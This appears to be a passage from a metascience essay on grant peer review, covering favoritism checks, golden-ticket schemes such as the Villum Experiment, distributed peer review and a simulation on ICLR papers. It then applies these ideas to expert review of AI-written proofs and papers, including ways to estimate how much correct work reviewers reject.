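Favoritism is harder to see, because a manager who is expert in a field will know many of the applicants. The funder would need to record ties such as shared papers, former employers and former students, and then check whether connected applicants win more often than strangers with similar scores. If they do, the results of the funded projects can help show why. Connected projects should do worse than the others if managers lower the bar for friends, and as well or better if managers know which people are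 good. This test needs names, and Goldstein and Kearney removed identifying details before taking the data out of the agency.

ARPA-E recruits program managers mainly by word of mouth, and 29 of the 32 managers in the National Academies' data were men. Managers return to universities and companies after a few years, so a funder should check whether they later work for anyone they funded.

A new manager may pitch whatever excites the field that year, and workshops full of leading experts may agree, so a fashionable program can look bold from inside the agency. Signs of this would be a portfolio concentrated in topics where other funders' spending is already rising, or successive managers launching programs on much the same theme. ARPA-E's search for neglected problems is meant to prevent this. For example, its 2010 carbon-capture program paid for approaches such as enzymes and cryogenics that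 the rest of the Department of Energy was not pursuing, and the department's fossil energy office later funded three of the 15 projects. A funder could routinely check for fashionable choices by counting other agencies' grants on a topic before each program launches and again five years later.

To find out whether managers choose better than the ranking, an agency would also have to fund a random sample of the high-scoring proposals that managers reject and follow them alongside the managers' choices. Detecting a difference between 42% and 52% in the share of projects with a patent application would take about 390 projects in each group. ARPA-E had funded a little over 500 projects in total by October 2016.

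## Acting on disagreement among reviewers

ARPA-E's program managers tended to pick proposals that at least one reviewer had rated highly, even if the others had not. A funder can also write that preference into its rules by giving each reviewer a "golden ticket", the right to have one proposal funded whatever the other reviewers think. This doesn't require a program manager.

### What the ticket assumes

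The argument for a golden ticket is that averaging the panel's scores discards what a lone supporter knows. Suppose one proposal scores 8, 3, 3 and 3 on a nine-point scale where 9 is best, and another scores 5, 4, 4 and 4, so both average 4.25. If reviewers' errors are independent, equally large and follow a bell curve, the two proposals have the same expected merit, and the 8 is high only by chance. A ticket improves on the average only if the supporter knows the topic better than the other reviewers, or if the others share a prejudice that the supporter doesn't have.

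Critics of conservative review usually have the second case in mind, but it arises only if most, though not all, reviewers share a prejudice. Suppose four in five reviewers mark down unconventional work. An unconventional proposal with three reviewers then has a 49% chance of getting at least one who doesn't, and one with ten reviewers has an 89% chance. A proposal that every reviewer opposes gets no lottery ticket.

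Evidence that split scores point to risky or novel work is mixed. Wang cites an experiment in which 605 experienced reviewers gave more scattered scores to mock reviews that described riskier research. But the journal reviewers whom Teplitskiy and colleagues studied disagreed no more about novel papers than about others. Reviewers do split often enough for a ticket to be usable. In one Swiss call that Wang examined, 53 of the 239 unfunded proposals (22%) had at least one reviewer voting above the funding boundary.

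The timing of the ticket also matters. *Wildcard in the review panel* (Feliciani, 2026) distinguishes tickets that reviewers use before they know their colleagues' opinions from those they use during or after the panel's discussion. Reviewers who use a ticket early are free of group pressure but may give it to a proposal that would have been funded anyway. Waiting makes that less likely, but a reviewer who has just heard everyone else criticize a proposal may not want to be seen backing it.

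### The Villum Experiment

The Villum Foundation, a private Danish funder of technical and natural sciences, has the longest-running golden ticket scheme. Since 2017, its Villum Experiment programme has funded ideas that ordinary panels might find premature or naive. The programme awards about 50 grants a year, each worth up to 2 million Danish kroner (roughly US$300,000) over at most two years.

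In 2025 the foundation added a lottery as the first stage because it had too many applications for its panel to read carefully. It drew 350 of 1,207 expressions of interest, using a public algorithm that ordered the entries by their titles, so that applicants could check the result. Only those 350 researchers could submit full proposals.

The Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process* describes how each proposal then went, without the applicant's name or CV, to three of 21 panel members, who have no ties to Danish research institutions and never meet. They scored it for originality, impact and appropriateness. The foundation's 2022 review form defines "appropriateness" as meaning that the idea probably wouldn't suit a conventional programme, so reviewers reward something that other panels hold against an applicant. Each reviewer could also cast one "decisive vote", with a written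 explanation. The foundation then ranked the proposals, checked the CVs of the likely winners and sent its recommendations to the board.

A decisive vote does not quite guarantee funding. The Villum Foundation says that it "strives to grant" every proposal that receives one, and an early version of its rule required the board to have strong arguments for rejecting a flagged idea.

Because Villum's reviewers never learn each other's scores, many votes probably go to proposals that would have won without them. Each panel member reads about 50 proposals. Suppose they vote for their favourite, scores follow a bell curve, and any two reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.18, as implied by the British trial described below. The favourite's average score would then be in the top 50 of 350 about 70% of the time, partly because the reviewer's own high score makes up a third of that average. Even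 with no correlation, the favourite would make the top 50 about 60% of the time. So perhaps six of the 21 votes would change a decision in a given year. More would do so if reviewers chose ideas they expected others to dislike.

Recio-Saucedo, Crane and colleagues (2022), in *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*, report that 31% of the grants in one Villum cycle came through the ticket. That figure counts every winner that received a ticket, and the share that needed one to be funded may be much smaller. They also credit the programme with funding more innovative proposals, but it combines anonymity, very short applications and the ticket, and its design does not separate their effects.

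Evaluations of the programme have mostly not tested whether the lone supporters were right. The foundation paid for one evaluation, Aarhus University's *A study of the influence of blind peer review*. For a related article, Aarhus University researchers interviewed 24 grantees about how they experienced the funding. According to Wang, the published study of risk-taking in the programme, by Bloch and colleagues (2026), also relied on interviews and surveys about how grantees perceive risk. Interviews and surveys can show whether winners felt free to try something strange, but judging the lone supporters' choices requires following the proposals they chose and comparable ones that nobody chose.

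*Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review* (Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider, 2025) uses the anonymity to study gender in 2,041 applications from 2017 to 2021. Women had a slightly but consistently lower success rate, mostly in the life-science panel. Because reviewers didn't know who had applied, Madsen and colleagues attribute the gap to the mix of fields and the shortage of highly experienced women among applicants. The gap disappeared when their model adjusted for these factors. They describe awards as depending only on ranked scores, which leaves out the decisive vote. Their result is a caution for funders who expect anonymity alone to equalize success rates, but it doesn't show whether unconventional ideas fared better.

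In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) has been moving slowly toward golden tickets. Gigerenzer and colleagues note that a 2022 law required it to consider alternatives to its funding practices. In 2023 the NSF announced a partnership with the Institute for Progress, a think tank, to design experiments, and its technology directorate described a golden ticket the same year. As of October 2025, Feliciani could find no public report on progress. Wang reports that the NSF announced an Office of Metascience in September 2026 and that its budget request for fiscal year 2027 proposes golden-ticket trials across the agency, without an outcome evaluation.

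Feliciani expects small numbers to be a problem for any such trial. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% in some measure of success takes 200 projects per group. If six tickets a year change a decision, as estimated for Villum, a funder would need more than 30 years to collect that many.

### Runners-up against lone supporters

Wang avoided the long wait by simulating tickets on existing papers. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, publishes each reviewer's score for the papers it rejects, and many of those papers later appear elsewhere and collect citations. Wang took 21,857 submissions from 2017 to 2024, excluding 2020, when the conference used an unusual scoring scale. Of these, 10,625 were rejected and had at least two scores.

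Wang used the simulation to test which rejected papers a conference should have added with a few more places. He set the number of extra places at 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of the papers accepted each year, and filled them by several rules. The outcome is a paper's citation percentile among all submissions from the same year, based on two years of citations. The table shows the results for 10%, or 686 places in total, as differences from a lottery among all the rejected papers.

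| Rule | Papers it picks first | Percentile points above a lottery (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Panel mean | Highest average score | 6.6 (4.1 to 8.7) |
| Highest score | Best single review | 5.6 (3.6 to 8.5) |
| Score variance | Most disagreement, in either direction | 1.9 (−0.3 to 4.3) |
| Minority support | One reviewer far above the next, given the mean | −1.1 (−3.6 to 1.0) |

Wang uses the minority-support rule as a stand-in for the golden ticket. It measures the gap between a paper's two highest scores and subtracts the part that the panel mean and the number of reviewers would predict. Of two papers scored 8, 3, 3, 3 and 5, 4, 4, 4, it ranks the first higher. Papers chosen by panel mean ended up 7.75 points higher than papers chosen by minority support, with an interval from 4.35 to 11.09. The advantage was 12.15 points when Wang counted three years of citations, which limits the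 sample to papers submitted by 2022. At the smallest budget, 1%, the advantage was 6.92 points, but the interval included zero.

Wang also tested whether minority support was practically equivalent to a lottery, which is a stronger claim than finding no significant difference. The test requires the whole 90% interval to lie within a margin considered too small to matter, here five points either way. At the 10% budget the interval ran from −3.30 to 0.63, so minority support passed. It failed at the 5% budget, and it would have failed at 10% with a margin of three points. Wang says he set the margin after seeing preliminary results, which makes the pass less convincing.

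A separate comparison gave a similar result. Wang paired rejected papers from the same year that had the same number of reviewers and the same mean score. In each pair, one paper had a supporter, meaning at least one score above that year's estimated acceptance threshold, and the other had none. In the 698 pairs with citation data for both papers, those with a supporter were 0.17 points higher on the citation measure (−2.60 to 2.76). When he allowed small differences in the mean score, the gap grew to 1.93 points, which could still be due to chance.

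The paper's title has the runners-up beating a golden ticket, which goes further than these results support. The minority-support rule deliberately removes the information in the panel mean to test whether a lone supporter adds anything. A real reviewer with a ticket would probably choose the paper they liked best, which is closer to the highest-score rule, and that rule did almost as well as the panel mean. When Wang added papers withdrawn after review, it did slightly better. Its advantage disappeared once he adjusted for the mean, so an enthusiastic review seems to be informative mainly because the other reviewers tend to agree with it. On this evidence, work chosen by golden ticket would average about as many citations as the runners-up, but no more.

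The variance rule beat minority support by about three points. A panel with one harsh critic counts as divided under the variance rule but not under minority support, so the gap may arise because lone critics are wrong more often than lone supporters are right. But the pattern is too unstable to rely on, since the variance rule did worse than a lottery in the 2017 and 2024 editions. The older evidence on grants is no clearer. Barnett and colleagues (2018), whom Wang discusses, found no link between disagreement and citations among 227 funded projects, but most proposals with one enthusiast and several sceptics had not been funded and so had no results.

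Wang's citation data cover only 69.8% of the rejected papers, and more than 40% are missing for the 2023 and 2024 editions. The minority-support rule selected 686 papers, of which 231 had no usable record. If those 231 had done as well as the average rejected paper, the rule would still be slightly behind a lottery. They would have to do 18 points better than the average rejected paper to put the rule five points ahead of a lottery. That seems unlikely but not impossible, because an untraced paper may have changed its title, and an audit of 150 untraced papers left most of them uncertain.

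Golden tickets are meant to find rare breakthroughs, which averages detect poorly. Compared with a lottery, a rule that moved two papers in a hundred from the middle of the distribution to the very top would raise the mean percentile by only one point, which is well within Wang's margin. Percentiles also hide differences at the top, since a paper that changes its field scores hardly better than one that is merely among the year's most cited. Wang acknowledges that a null result on the mean is not definite evidence about the extremes.

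The simulated tickets also differ from real ones in ways that could matter. ICLR gives each reviewer a new alias for every paper, so Wang could not limit anyone to one ticket, and people may use real tickets carefully because they are scarce. A reviewer with a single ticket may also know things that a score doesn't express. Some scores may have been changed after discussion, which would hide reviewers who first supported a paper and then gave in. Finally, the papers reported finished research, while a grant panel judges proposed work.

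### Funding below the line

Wang cites a precedent in grants for funding runners-up, taken from a 2015 study by Danthi and colleagues. When the US stimulus law, the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, gave the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute extra money, the institute funded 165 R01 grants that its funding line would have excluded, alongside 458 that met it. The extra grants were shorter and smaller. Their citation impact per million dollars, adjusted for differences between fields and years, did not differ significantly from that of the others.

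This suggests that projects just below the line are not much worse than those above it, but the lack of a clear difference doesn't prove they are equal. Measuring results per dollar may also have made the extra grants look better than they were, because applicants with small grants often have other funding. And the institute may have chosen the extra grants more carefully than if it had strictly followed the ranking.

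Funding the runners-up does little to correct a bias that reviewers share against novel proposals, because the same biased scores determine who the runners-up are. In the earlier model, where only the top 20% of proposals were funded, a good conventional proposal won 56% of the time and an equally good novel one 37%. Making 10% more awards by going down the ranking raises these figures to about 59% and 39%, so the gap barely changes.

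### How scientists weigh disagreement

A funder could also give disagreement some weight in the ranking itself. *Choose Your Moments*, by Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, tested whether scientists would want that. In the main experiment, 313 biomedical researchers with NIH grants each ranked the projects in four sets of four by funding priority. Each project had the title and abstract of a real grant and 30 invented reviewer scores.

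The researchers cared mostly about the average score but also liked disagreement. They accepted an average 0.1 points lower on the nine-point scale if the variance of the scores (the average squared distance from the mean) was one unit higher. Raising the mean by one standard deviation increased a project's chance of being chosen by 18 percentage points, compared with 1.8 points for the variance. Suppose two projects both average 6.3, with variances of 3.3 and 9.5. A ranking by mean puts both near the 50th percentile, while the researchers' preferences put the first at the 44th and the second at the 63rd.

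Scientists who worked close to a project's topic had a stronger preference for projects that reviewers disagreed about, and those far from it had almost none. This fits the idea that disagreement is informative to people who can interpret it. Researchers did not favour projects whose scores split into two camps, and they did not give a very bad score more weight than a very good one. This last result counts against one argument for golden tickets, that a single hostile review does unfair damage, at least among people who see 30 scores at once instead of three.

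In a second experiment, 250 other researchers chose four projects out of ten and then had to drop one. The project they dropped tended to have more disputed scores than those they kept. When the budget grew instead, they did not add disputed projects. Budget cuts therefore seem to reduce people's tolerance for disagreement among reviewers.

Carson and colleagues applied these preferences to four sets of scores and found that doing so changed about 5% of funding decisions. The 10% figure in their abstract is based on the preferences of the scientists closest to each topic. These results are based on what people said they would fund, and the study has no data on how any of the projects turned out. Only 9% of the scientists contacted completed either experiment.

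If a funder copied the formula literally, a hostile reviewer could sometimes help a proposal by lowering its score. If the formula is the mean plus a tenth of the variance, a proposal rated 9, 9, 9 and 2 gets 8.17. If the critic lowers the 2 to a 1, the mean falls by 0.25 but the variance term rises by 0.28, so the proposal gets 8.20. Carson and colleagues suggest using variance only to break ties between equal means, which is simpler and avoids the problem except among exact ties.

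Nobody has yet tested their formula against results. Wang ranked papers by variance alone, a much more extreme rule than adding a small bonus to the mean. Someone could use his public dataset to test the bonus.

### Applicants as reviewers

If one reviewer's score is mostly noise, a funder can also collect more scores. Distributed peer review, which astronomers developed for allocating telescope time, does this cheaply by requiring every applicant to review a handful of the other proposals in the same call. The funder assigns the proposals, checks for conflicts of interest, and combines the scores.

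The UK Metascience Unit tried distributed peer review, in which applicants review each other's proposals, on a British call. It cut about three months from the process, making decisions 53% to 65% faster than usual, and 84% of applicants agreed that it had expanded their knowledge of the field. Because each proposal received many scores, the unit could also measure how reliability changes with the number of reviewers. The reliability of the average score rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine.

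This is almost exactly what averaging alone would produce. The Spearman-Brown formula, a standard result in the theory of psychological tests, gives the reliability of an average of $n$ scores as

$$\rho_n = \frac{n\,r}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

where $r$ is the reliability of one score. If three reviewers reach 0.4, then $r$ is 0.18, and nine reviewers should reach 0.67, which rounds to the 0.7 in the trial. Applicants therefore seem to behave like ordinary noisy judges, each adding about the same amount of information. Progress gets slow after that. Reaching 0.8 would take 18 reviewers and reaching 0.9 about 41.

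Reliability measures how much reviewers agree, and they can agree because they share a prejudice. Suppose a fifth of the proposals are unconventional and every reviewer applies the half-point penalty from the earlier example. If $r$ would have been 0.18 without the penalty, the penalty raises it to 0.21 and raises the reliability of nine reviewers from 0.67 to 0.70. A funder that tracked only reliability would conclude that its review had improved, but the penalty would remain even if it averaged more scores.

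The Volkswagen Foundation compared review by applicants with review by a traditional panel in the 2024 round of its "Open Up" call for the humanities and social sciences. Stafford, Butters and colleagues, in *Evaluating Distributed Peer Review at the Volkswagen Foundation*, report that both groups assessed the same 140 proposals, and that the foundation promised to fund both sets of choices. The panel selected 11 and the applicants selected 10, with only three in common. If both had chosen at random, they would have shared about one, and would have shared three or more about 3% of the time. The two methods agreed more than chance would predict, but most of the awards would have depended on which one the foundation used.

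The differences could be noise, or applicants may value different things than senior panel members do. One could compare the novelty of the seven proposals that only the applicants chose with that of the eight that only the panel chose, although these numbers are very small.

Stafford writes in a personal commentary, *Distributed Peer Review*, that the trial found no sign of applicants marking down rivals to help themselves. Each applicant read only four or five proposals, and they probably didn't know enough about the other scores to cheat effectively. Reviewers from distant disciplines gave the same scores on average as reviewers from close ones, whereas the specialists in Boudreau and colleagues' experiment were harsher on work near their own.

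Stafford also says that no number of additional reviewers would have produced a stable ranking of these proposals. Under the Spearman-Brown formula, enough independent reviewers always would, so the claim is easiest to accept if it refers to the number of reviewers a real call can supply. He suspects that reviewers apply different standards, some caring most about methods and others about impact or the chance of failure. If so, a high average partly reflects which standards are most common among the reviewers, and a proposal that is outstanding by an uncommon standard will do badly however many people read it. A golden ticket could help such a proposal if one of the few reviewers who hold that standard reads it.

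Stafford suggests that reviewers might agree more easily if funders asked them to identify only the proposals that can't work, perhaps the bottom tenth. This would make the screen before a lottery more consistent, but not necessarily safer for unconventional work, because reviewers can agree on a wrong verdict, as Capecchi's reviewers did.

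## Reviewing unconventional AI outputs

Experts who review AI systems' work can make the same mistake as Capecchi's reviewers. An AI system can now write a proof or research paper using an approach no specialist would have taken. Several groups of experts judged such work in 2026, but none measured how often they rejected correct work. Their verdicts suggest which correct work is most likely to be rejected, and a team can estimate how much correct work it rejects by rechecking some of its rejections.

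### How experts judged AI proofs and papers

The most careful test comes from First Proof, a project run by mathematicians. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten research problems whose solutions the contributors had not yet published. The systems produced 39 solutions, and two or three specialist referees read each one without knowing which system had written it. Editors rated each solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. The editors told the referees that a correct and comprehensible proof should get at least "minor revisions", however bad the writing or the citations.

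Unconventional proofs could do well under this rule. The contributing mathematicians had taken four to five weeks to solve one problem, about a heat equation with random noise. One system solved it by a different route and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result, and all three referees rated its proof essentially flawless. The rejections also seem to have been based on mathematical faults rather than taste. On the first six problems the editors rejected 13 of 23 solutions, and in their summaries they cited a false statement, an unsupported step or a missing part of the proof each time. But no second group of referees read the rejected proofs, so nobody knows whether any of the 13 should have been accepted.

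Journals with ordinary standards would probably have rejected some of the correct proofs. Referees agreed that one correct topology solution fell below publication standard, partly because it was far too long. A correct geometry solution followed a published paper line by line in places without citing it, which would probably get a human author's manuscript rejected immediately. A reviewer who gives such a manuscript a single verdict rejects a correct result along with the bad writing.

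OpenAI released a much larger set of proofs in October 2026. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published the 722 manuscripts it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

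Some mathematicians reacted first to the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told *Scientific American* that he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who found one paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects some serious errors, but he also expects most of the manuscripts to prove correct or fixable. If he is right, mathematicians who delete unreadable manuscripts on sight will delete some correct results.

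Researchers could use these manuscripts to measure false rejection directly. They could take 100 manuscripts whose main results have Lean proofs, remove every mention of the proofs, and mix the manuscripts with others that contain known errors, such as the three that OpenAI withdrew. Referees would judge them all by a journal's usual rules. If they rejected 20 of the 100 with Lean proofs, the false-rejection rate would be 20%, with an exact 95% interval of about 13% to 29%. Comparing rejection rates for familiar and unfamiliar methods would show whether referees penalize the unfamiliar ones. The researchers would have to exclude rejections where the written proof contains a mistake that the Lean version doesn't.

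Research papers are harder to judge than proofs. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. They gave each question to an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out long tasks on its own, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, clearly rejecting both.

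These graders had reasons to be biased, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and they had spent months answering the same questions in their own way. But bias against novelty doesn't explain the scores well. One paper got 3 out of 4 for originality, its highest mark, and the main complaints were about hand-picked or artificial data and conclusions that didn't follow. AI reviewers raised many of the same objections. Since both papers were poor, the study couldn't show whether the graders would wrongly reject a good one. The graders also found a few minor results interesting, which an overall verdict of "reject" would hide.

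Most AI-written papers may currently be weak. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that none of 135 AI-generated papers met all the criteria scientists had set. At that rate, a reviewer who rejected every paper unread would almost always be right, so high accuracy doesn't show that a reviewer can recognize a good paper. WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals* (2026) reports that the manuscripts most likely to be published in the journal *Organization Science* were those a detection program rated as containing very little AI text. This correlation is similarly hard to interpret, because AI-assisted papers may have been worse or editors may have disliked the prose.

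The closest anyone has come to counting false rejections is a study that used an AI judge. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* three times. The AI judge compared the 1,395 proofs with the standard human ones and classed 29 as errors. Two human experts then reviewed all 29, and the number of errors fell to 26, so at least three of the error verdicts, or about one in ten, were wrong (the exact 95% interval is 2% to 27%).

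The same three mistakes amount to only 0.2% of all correct proofs. A reviewer needs both numbers, the first to help judge whether rejected outputs are worth reopening and the second to know the chance that a correct output gets rejected.

The judge does not seem to have been harsher on unconventional proofs. About 27% of the proofs took a genuinely different route from the human one, and one of the three wrongly rejected proofs did too, based on the changes in the totals, but three is too few to detect a penalty. The judge more often made the opposite mistake. Of the 29 errors, 11 were in proofs that it first accepted as valid alternatives, before a separate audit found contradictions in their geometry. Euclid is also an easy test, because every proposition is known to be true and has a familiar proof.

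### Where the comparison with grants breaks down

A grant pays for a test, so if a lottery funds a weak proposal, the funder loses the money, and the project's failure usually harms nobody else. But people may act on an accepted AI output immediately, by building on a proof or running code. In OpenAI's release, a sign error invalidated a construction that two other manuscripts relied on, so the company withdrew three papers instead of one. A lottery is therefore a reasonable way to choose which doubtful outputs get another check, but it should never decide which ones people accept.

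A computer can check some AI outputs, such as formal proofs, but it cannot tell whether a proposed experiment will work. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI released complete Lean proofs of ten earlier results. Lean checks a strange argument the same way as a familiar one, so reviewers' taste does not affect whether such a proof is valid. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review when there is no formal proof.

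Lean can check a formal proof that a statement follows from its assumptions, but experts still have to confirm that the statement means what mathematicians think it means. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* adds that they also have to assess the result's significance. Experts need to check that the result is new, too. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, an OpenAI manager announced in 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, when it had only found existing solutions in the literature.

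AI systems also produce far more work than reviewers can read. In First Proof, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attempted all ten problems for $117. Thirty referees met for two days to grade the 39 solutions from all four systems, or about a day and a half of expert time per solution. At that rate, one expert would need about five working years to referee OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. Grant applicants, by contrast, spend so long on each proposal that the effort limits how many they submit.

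AI outputs that criticize other people's work can be especially time-consuming to review. Durrett's *In defense of astrophysics* (2026) examined a claim that Claude had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. The astrophysicist Paul Torrey checked a few of them in papers he knew. Durrett reports that many of the supposed errors were the AI's own mistakes, which human experts could spot quickly. A few checks in familiar papers can't show how many of the 872 are genuine, but checking 50 drawn at random would give a fair estimate.

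One way to reduce the volume of submissions is to penalize wrong answers. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, a wrong solution in *First Proof*'s third batch could score below zero, while a blank one scored zero. If a correct proof earned one point and a wrong one lost one point, a system would do best to submit only proofs that were at least 50% likely to be correct. This rule saves referees' time, but it also discourages attempts that are unlikely to succeed, much as a grant that ends after one failure discourages risky research.

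Reviewers' taste can also shape an AI model more directly than it shapes a scientist, because developers often train models on people's verdicts. As an invented example, suppose one in five of a model's correct outputs is unconventional, and reviewers accept 60% of these but 80% of the correct conventional ones. If the developer trains each new version to match the mix of accepted outputs, the unconventional share falls from 20% to 16%, then to 12%, and to under 10% after three rounds. Reviewers would see less unconventional work to reject each round, so their review would look more reliable. The real effect depends on how the developer uses the verdicts.

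Whether an unconventional output is accepted also depends on how the developer handles disagreement among reviewers. Suppose 40% of qualified reviewers would accept a particular output. If three of them vote and the developer keeps only the majority verdict, the output passes 35% of the time. With enough reviewers it would almost never pass, though four in ten would support it. Training on the individual votes would preserve the information about this minority support.

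*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) discarded referee disagreement when it built a test for AI systems that grade proofs. It started from First Proof's 39 solutions, removed every solution from one error-prone system, and then removed every remaining solution on which the referees disagreed. That left 16, of which 13 were flawed. Dropping the disputed cases makes sense for a test that needs trustworthy answers. But a developer who tuned a grader on this set would see only undisputed cases, most of them flawed, and might never learn what a sound but controversial proof looks like.

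Finally, a model's record may be a poor guide to its next version. HHMI could choose scientists based on their past work because a scientist is still the same person after the appointment. Li and colleagues gave the same 465 propositions to two newer models, and the results show how much models can differ.

| Model | Proofs that took a different route from the human one | Proofs with errors |
|---|---|---|
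| Claude Opus 4.6 (three runs) | 27% | 1.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (one run) | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra (one run) | 35% | 0% |

Human experts reviewed the error verdicts only for Opus, so the other two rows rely on the AI judge alone. Even so, reviewers used to Opus 4.6 would expect too many errors from either newer model and misjudge how often its proofs looked unfamiliar.

### A procedure for reviewers

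The grant remedies can still inform a procedure for reviewing AI outputs. The table lists four steps and distinguishes the parts supported by evidence from those that are inferred. Combining the steps is itself an inference and still needs a trial.

| Step | What the team does | What supports it | What is inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify | Runs every mechanical check before anyone scores the output | Lean proofs, and the false citations that First Proof's referees found | That checking first leaves less room for taste in other fields |
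| Score | Records each reviewer's separate scores and the reason for any rejection | First Proof's rule on correct but badly written proofs | That the reasons help to find correct work among the rejections |
| Recheck | Sends some rejected outputs to new reviewers | Sampling theory, and citation data on rejected conference papers | That high-scored AI rejections are the likeliest to be correct |
| Adjust | Sets the amount of checking by the model version's record | The differences that Li and colleagues found between models | The thresholds, and when to start the record again |

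Mechanical checks include running the code, repeating the calculations, looking up the citations and, where possible, translating a proof into Lean. Some of these take only minutes. One First Proof solution relied on a theorem that does not appear in the paper it cited, which anyone could have discovered by opening that paper. Another cited a result as if it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", and Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would struggle to find that error. Quick checks therefore remove only part of the experts' work. Reviewers should also ask for the code, data and logs behind a paper, because problems with how the AI system produced it may not be visible in the finished manuscript.

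First Proof's referees often found that AI solutions explained routine steps in great detail and the hardest ones only briefly. A reviewer short of time should therefore find the hardest step and read it first, since a long and careful opening may be weak evidence that the rest is sound.

Reviewers should score outputs independently, judging at least whether the claim is correct and whether the manuscript is good enough to use. They should also record why they rejected an output. A specific error is evidence that the output is wrong, and someone else can check it. Outputs rejected because a reviewer couldn't follow or didn't believe them are the most likely to include sound unconventional work, since neither reason is evidence of a mistake. An AI system can rewrite a confusing paper in minutes, so a team can ask for a clearer version before it decides. The same request would be a heavy demand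 on a grant applicant.

Reviewers need a consistent rule for borderline cases. First Proof asked its referees whether they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix a solution's mistake without further review. If so, the solution counted as needing only minor revisions. The same question works for code or data analysis, and it keeps reviewers from rejecting a good, unusual idea over a small mistake.

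### Estimating what review has lost

Suppose a team reviews 1,000 outputs and rejects 900. It draws 100 of the rejected ones at random, has new reviewers recheck them, and finds that 4 are correct. The best estimate is that 4% of the rejected outputs, or 36, are correct. The exact 95% interval runs from $p_L$ to $p_U$, which solve

$$\sum_{k=4}^{100}\binom{100}{k}p_L^{\,k}(1-p_L)^{100-k}=0.025, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{100}{k}p_U^{\,k}(1-p_U)^{100-k}=0.025$$

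The lower limit is the share at which a sample would contain four or more correct outputs only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the share at which it would contain four or fewer only 2.5% of the time. They come to 1.1% and 9.9%, so the team has probably rejected between 10 and 89 correct outputs. (The true interval is slightly narrower, because the team has already rechecked a ninth of the pile.)

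A 4% loss has to be compared with the amount of correct work the team accepted, even if it sounds small. Suppose 80 of the 100 accepted outputs are correct.

| | Low end | Best estimate | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs rejected | 10 | 36 | 89 |
| Correct outputs accepted | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Share of all correct outputs that the team rejected | 11% | 31% | 53% |

The review has discarded almost a third of the correct work on the best estimate, and more than half at the high end. Even if the recheck had found no correct outputs, the upper limit would still be 3.6%, or about 33 correct outputs lost.

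Since the team draws the sample at random, every rejected output has the same chance of a recheck, including those that all the reviewers disliked. The estimate therefore holds even if the outputs resemble one another or contain the same mistake. It does depend on the new reviewers being right. If they wrongly accept a share $f$ of the incorrect outputs and wrongly reject a share $m$ of the correct ones, and $r$ is the share they call correct, the true share is

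$$\pi = \frac{r-f}{1-f-m}$$

With $r$ at 4%, $f$ at 2% and $m$ at 10%, the true share is 2.3%, or about 20 lost outputs instead of 36. About half of the apparent finds would be mistakes, so the second review has to be more thorough than the first. The new reviewers should not know the earlier verdict, and the team should mix in some accepted outputs so that the reviewers can't guess it.

A team that wants to recover lost work, not just count it, may do better by rechecking the highest-scored rejections. Among rejected conference papers, those with the highest average scores later collected more citations than those with one lone supporter. That evidence is about citations to papers, so it suggests but doesn't show that high-scored rejections include more correct AI outputs. But this recheck can't measure the total loss. If 6 of the 50 highest-scored rejections prove correct, applying that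 12% to all 900 rejections would put the loss at 108, which is almost certainly too high if the scores are informative.

The team can instead recheck the 50 highest-scored rejections and 50 drawn at random from the other 850. Suppose it finds six correct outputs in the first group and one in the second. It has then recovered seven correct outputs instead of four, and it estimates the total loss at 6 + 850 × 1/50 = 23. The interval runs from 7 to about 96, a little wider than before, because fewer rechecks cover the other 850.

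A smoother version would borrow from the lottery designs and give every rejected output some chance of a recheck, with better odds for higher scores. In the estimate, each correct output the team finds counts as 1 divided by its chance of selection, so one with a one-in-five chance counts as five. No output should have a chance of zero, because the sample would then contain no information about outputs like it.

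Checking whether the losses fall mainly on unconventional work is harder. The team would have to label outputs as conventional or unconventional before the review, for example by whether they follow a known route to the result. If 8% of the rejected unconventional outputs and 2% of the rejected conventional ones were correct, the team would need to recheck about 200 from each group, by the formula used earlier for trial sizes. One sample with four correct outputs is too small to settle the question, so the team would need to pool several rounds.

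A clear difference between the groups would not prove that reviewers are biased. If a model's unconventional outputs were correct more often to begin with, more correct ones would be rejected even if reviewers were impartial. The fair comparison is the share of correct outputs that reviewers rejected in each group, which requires checking the accepted outputs too.

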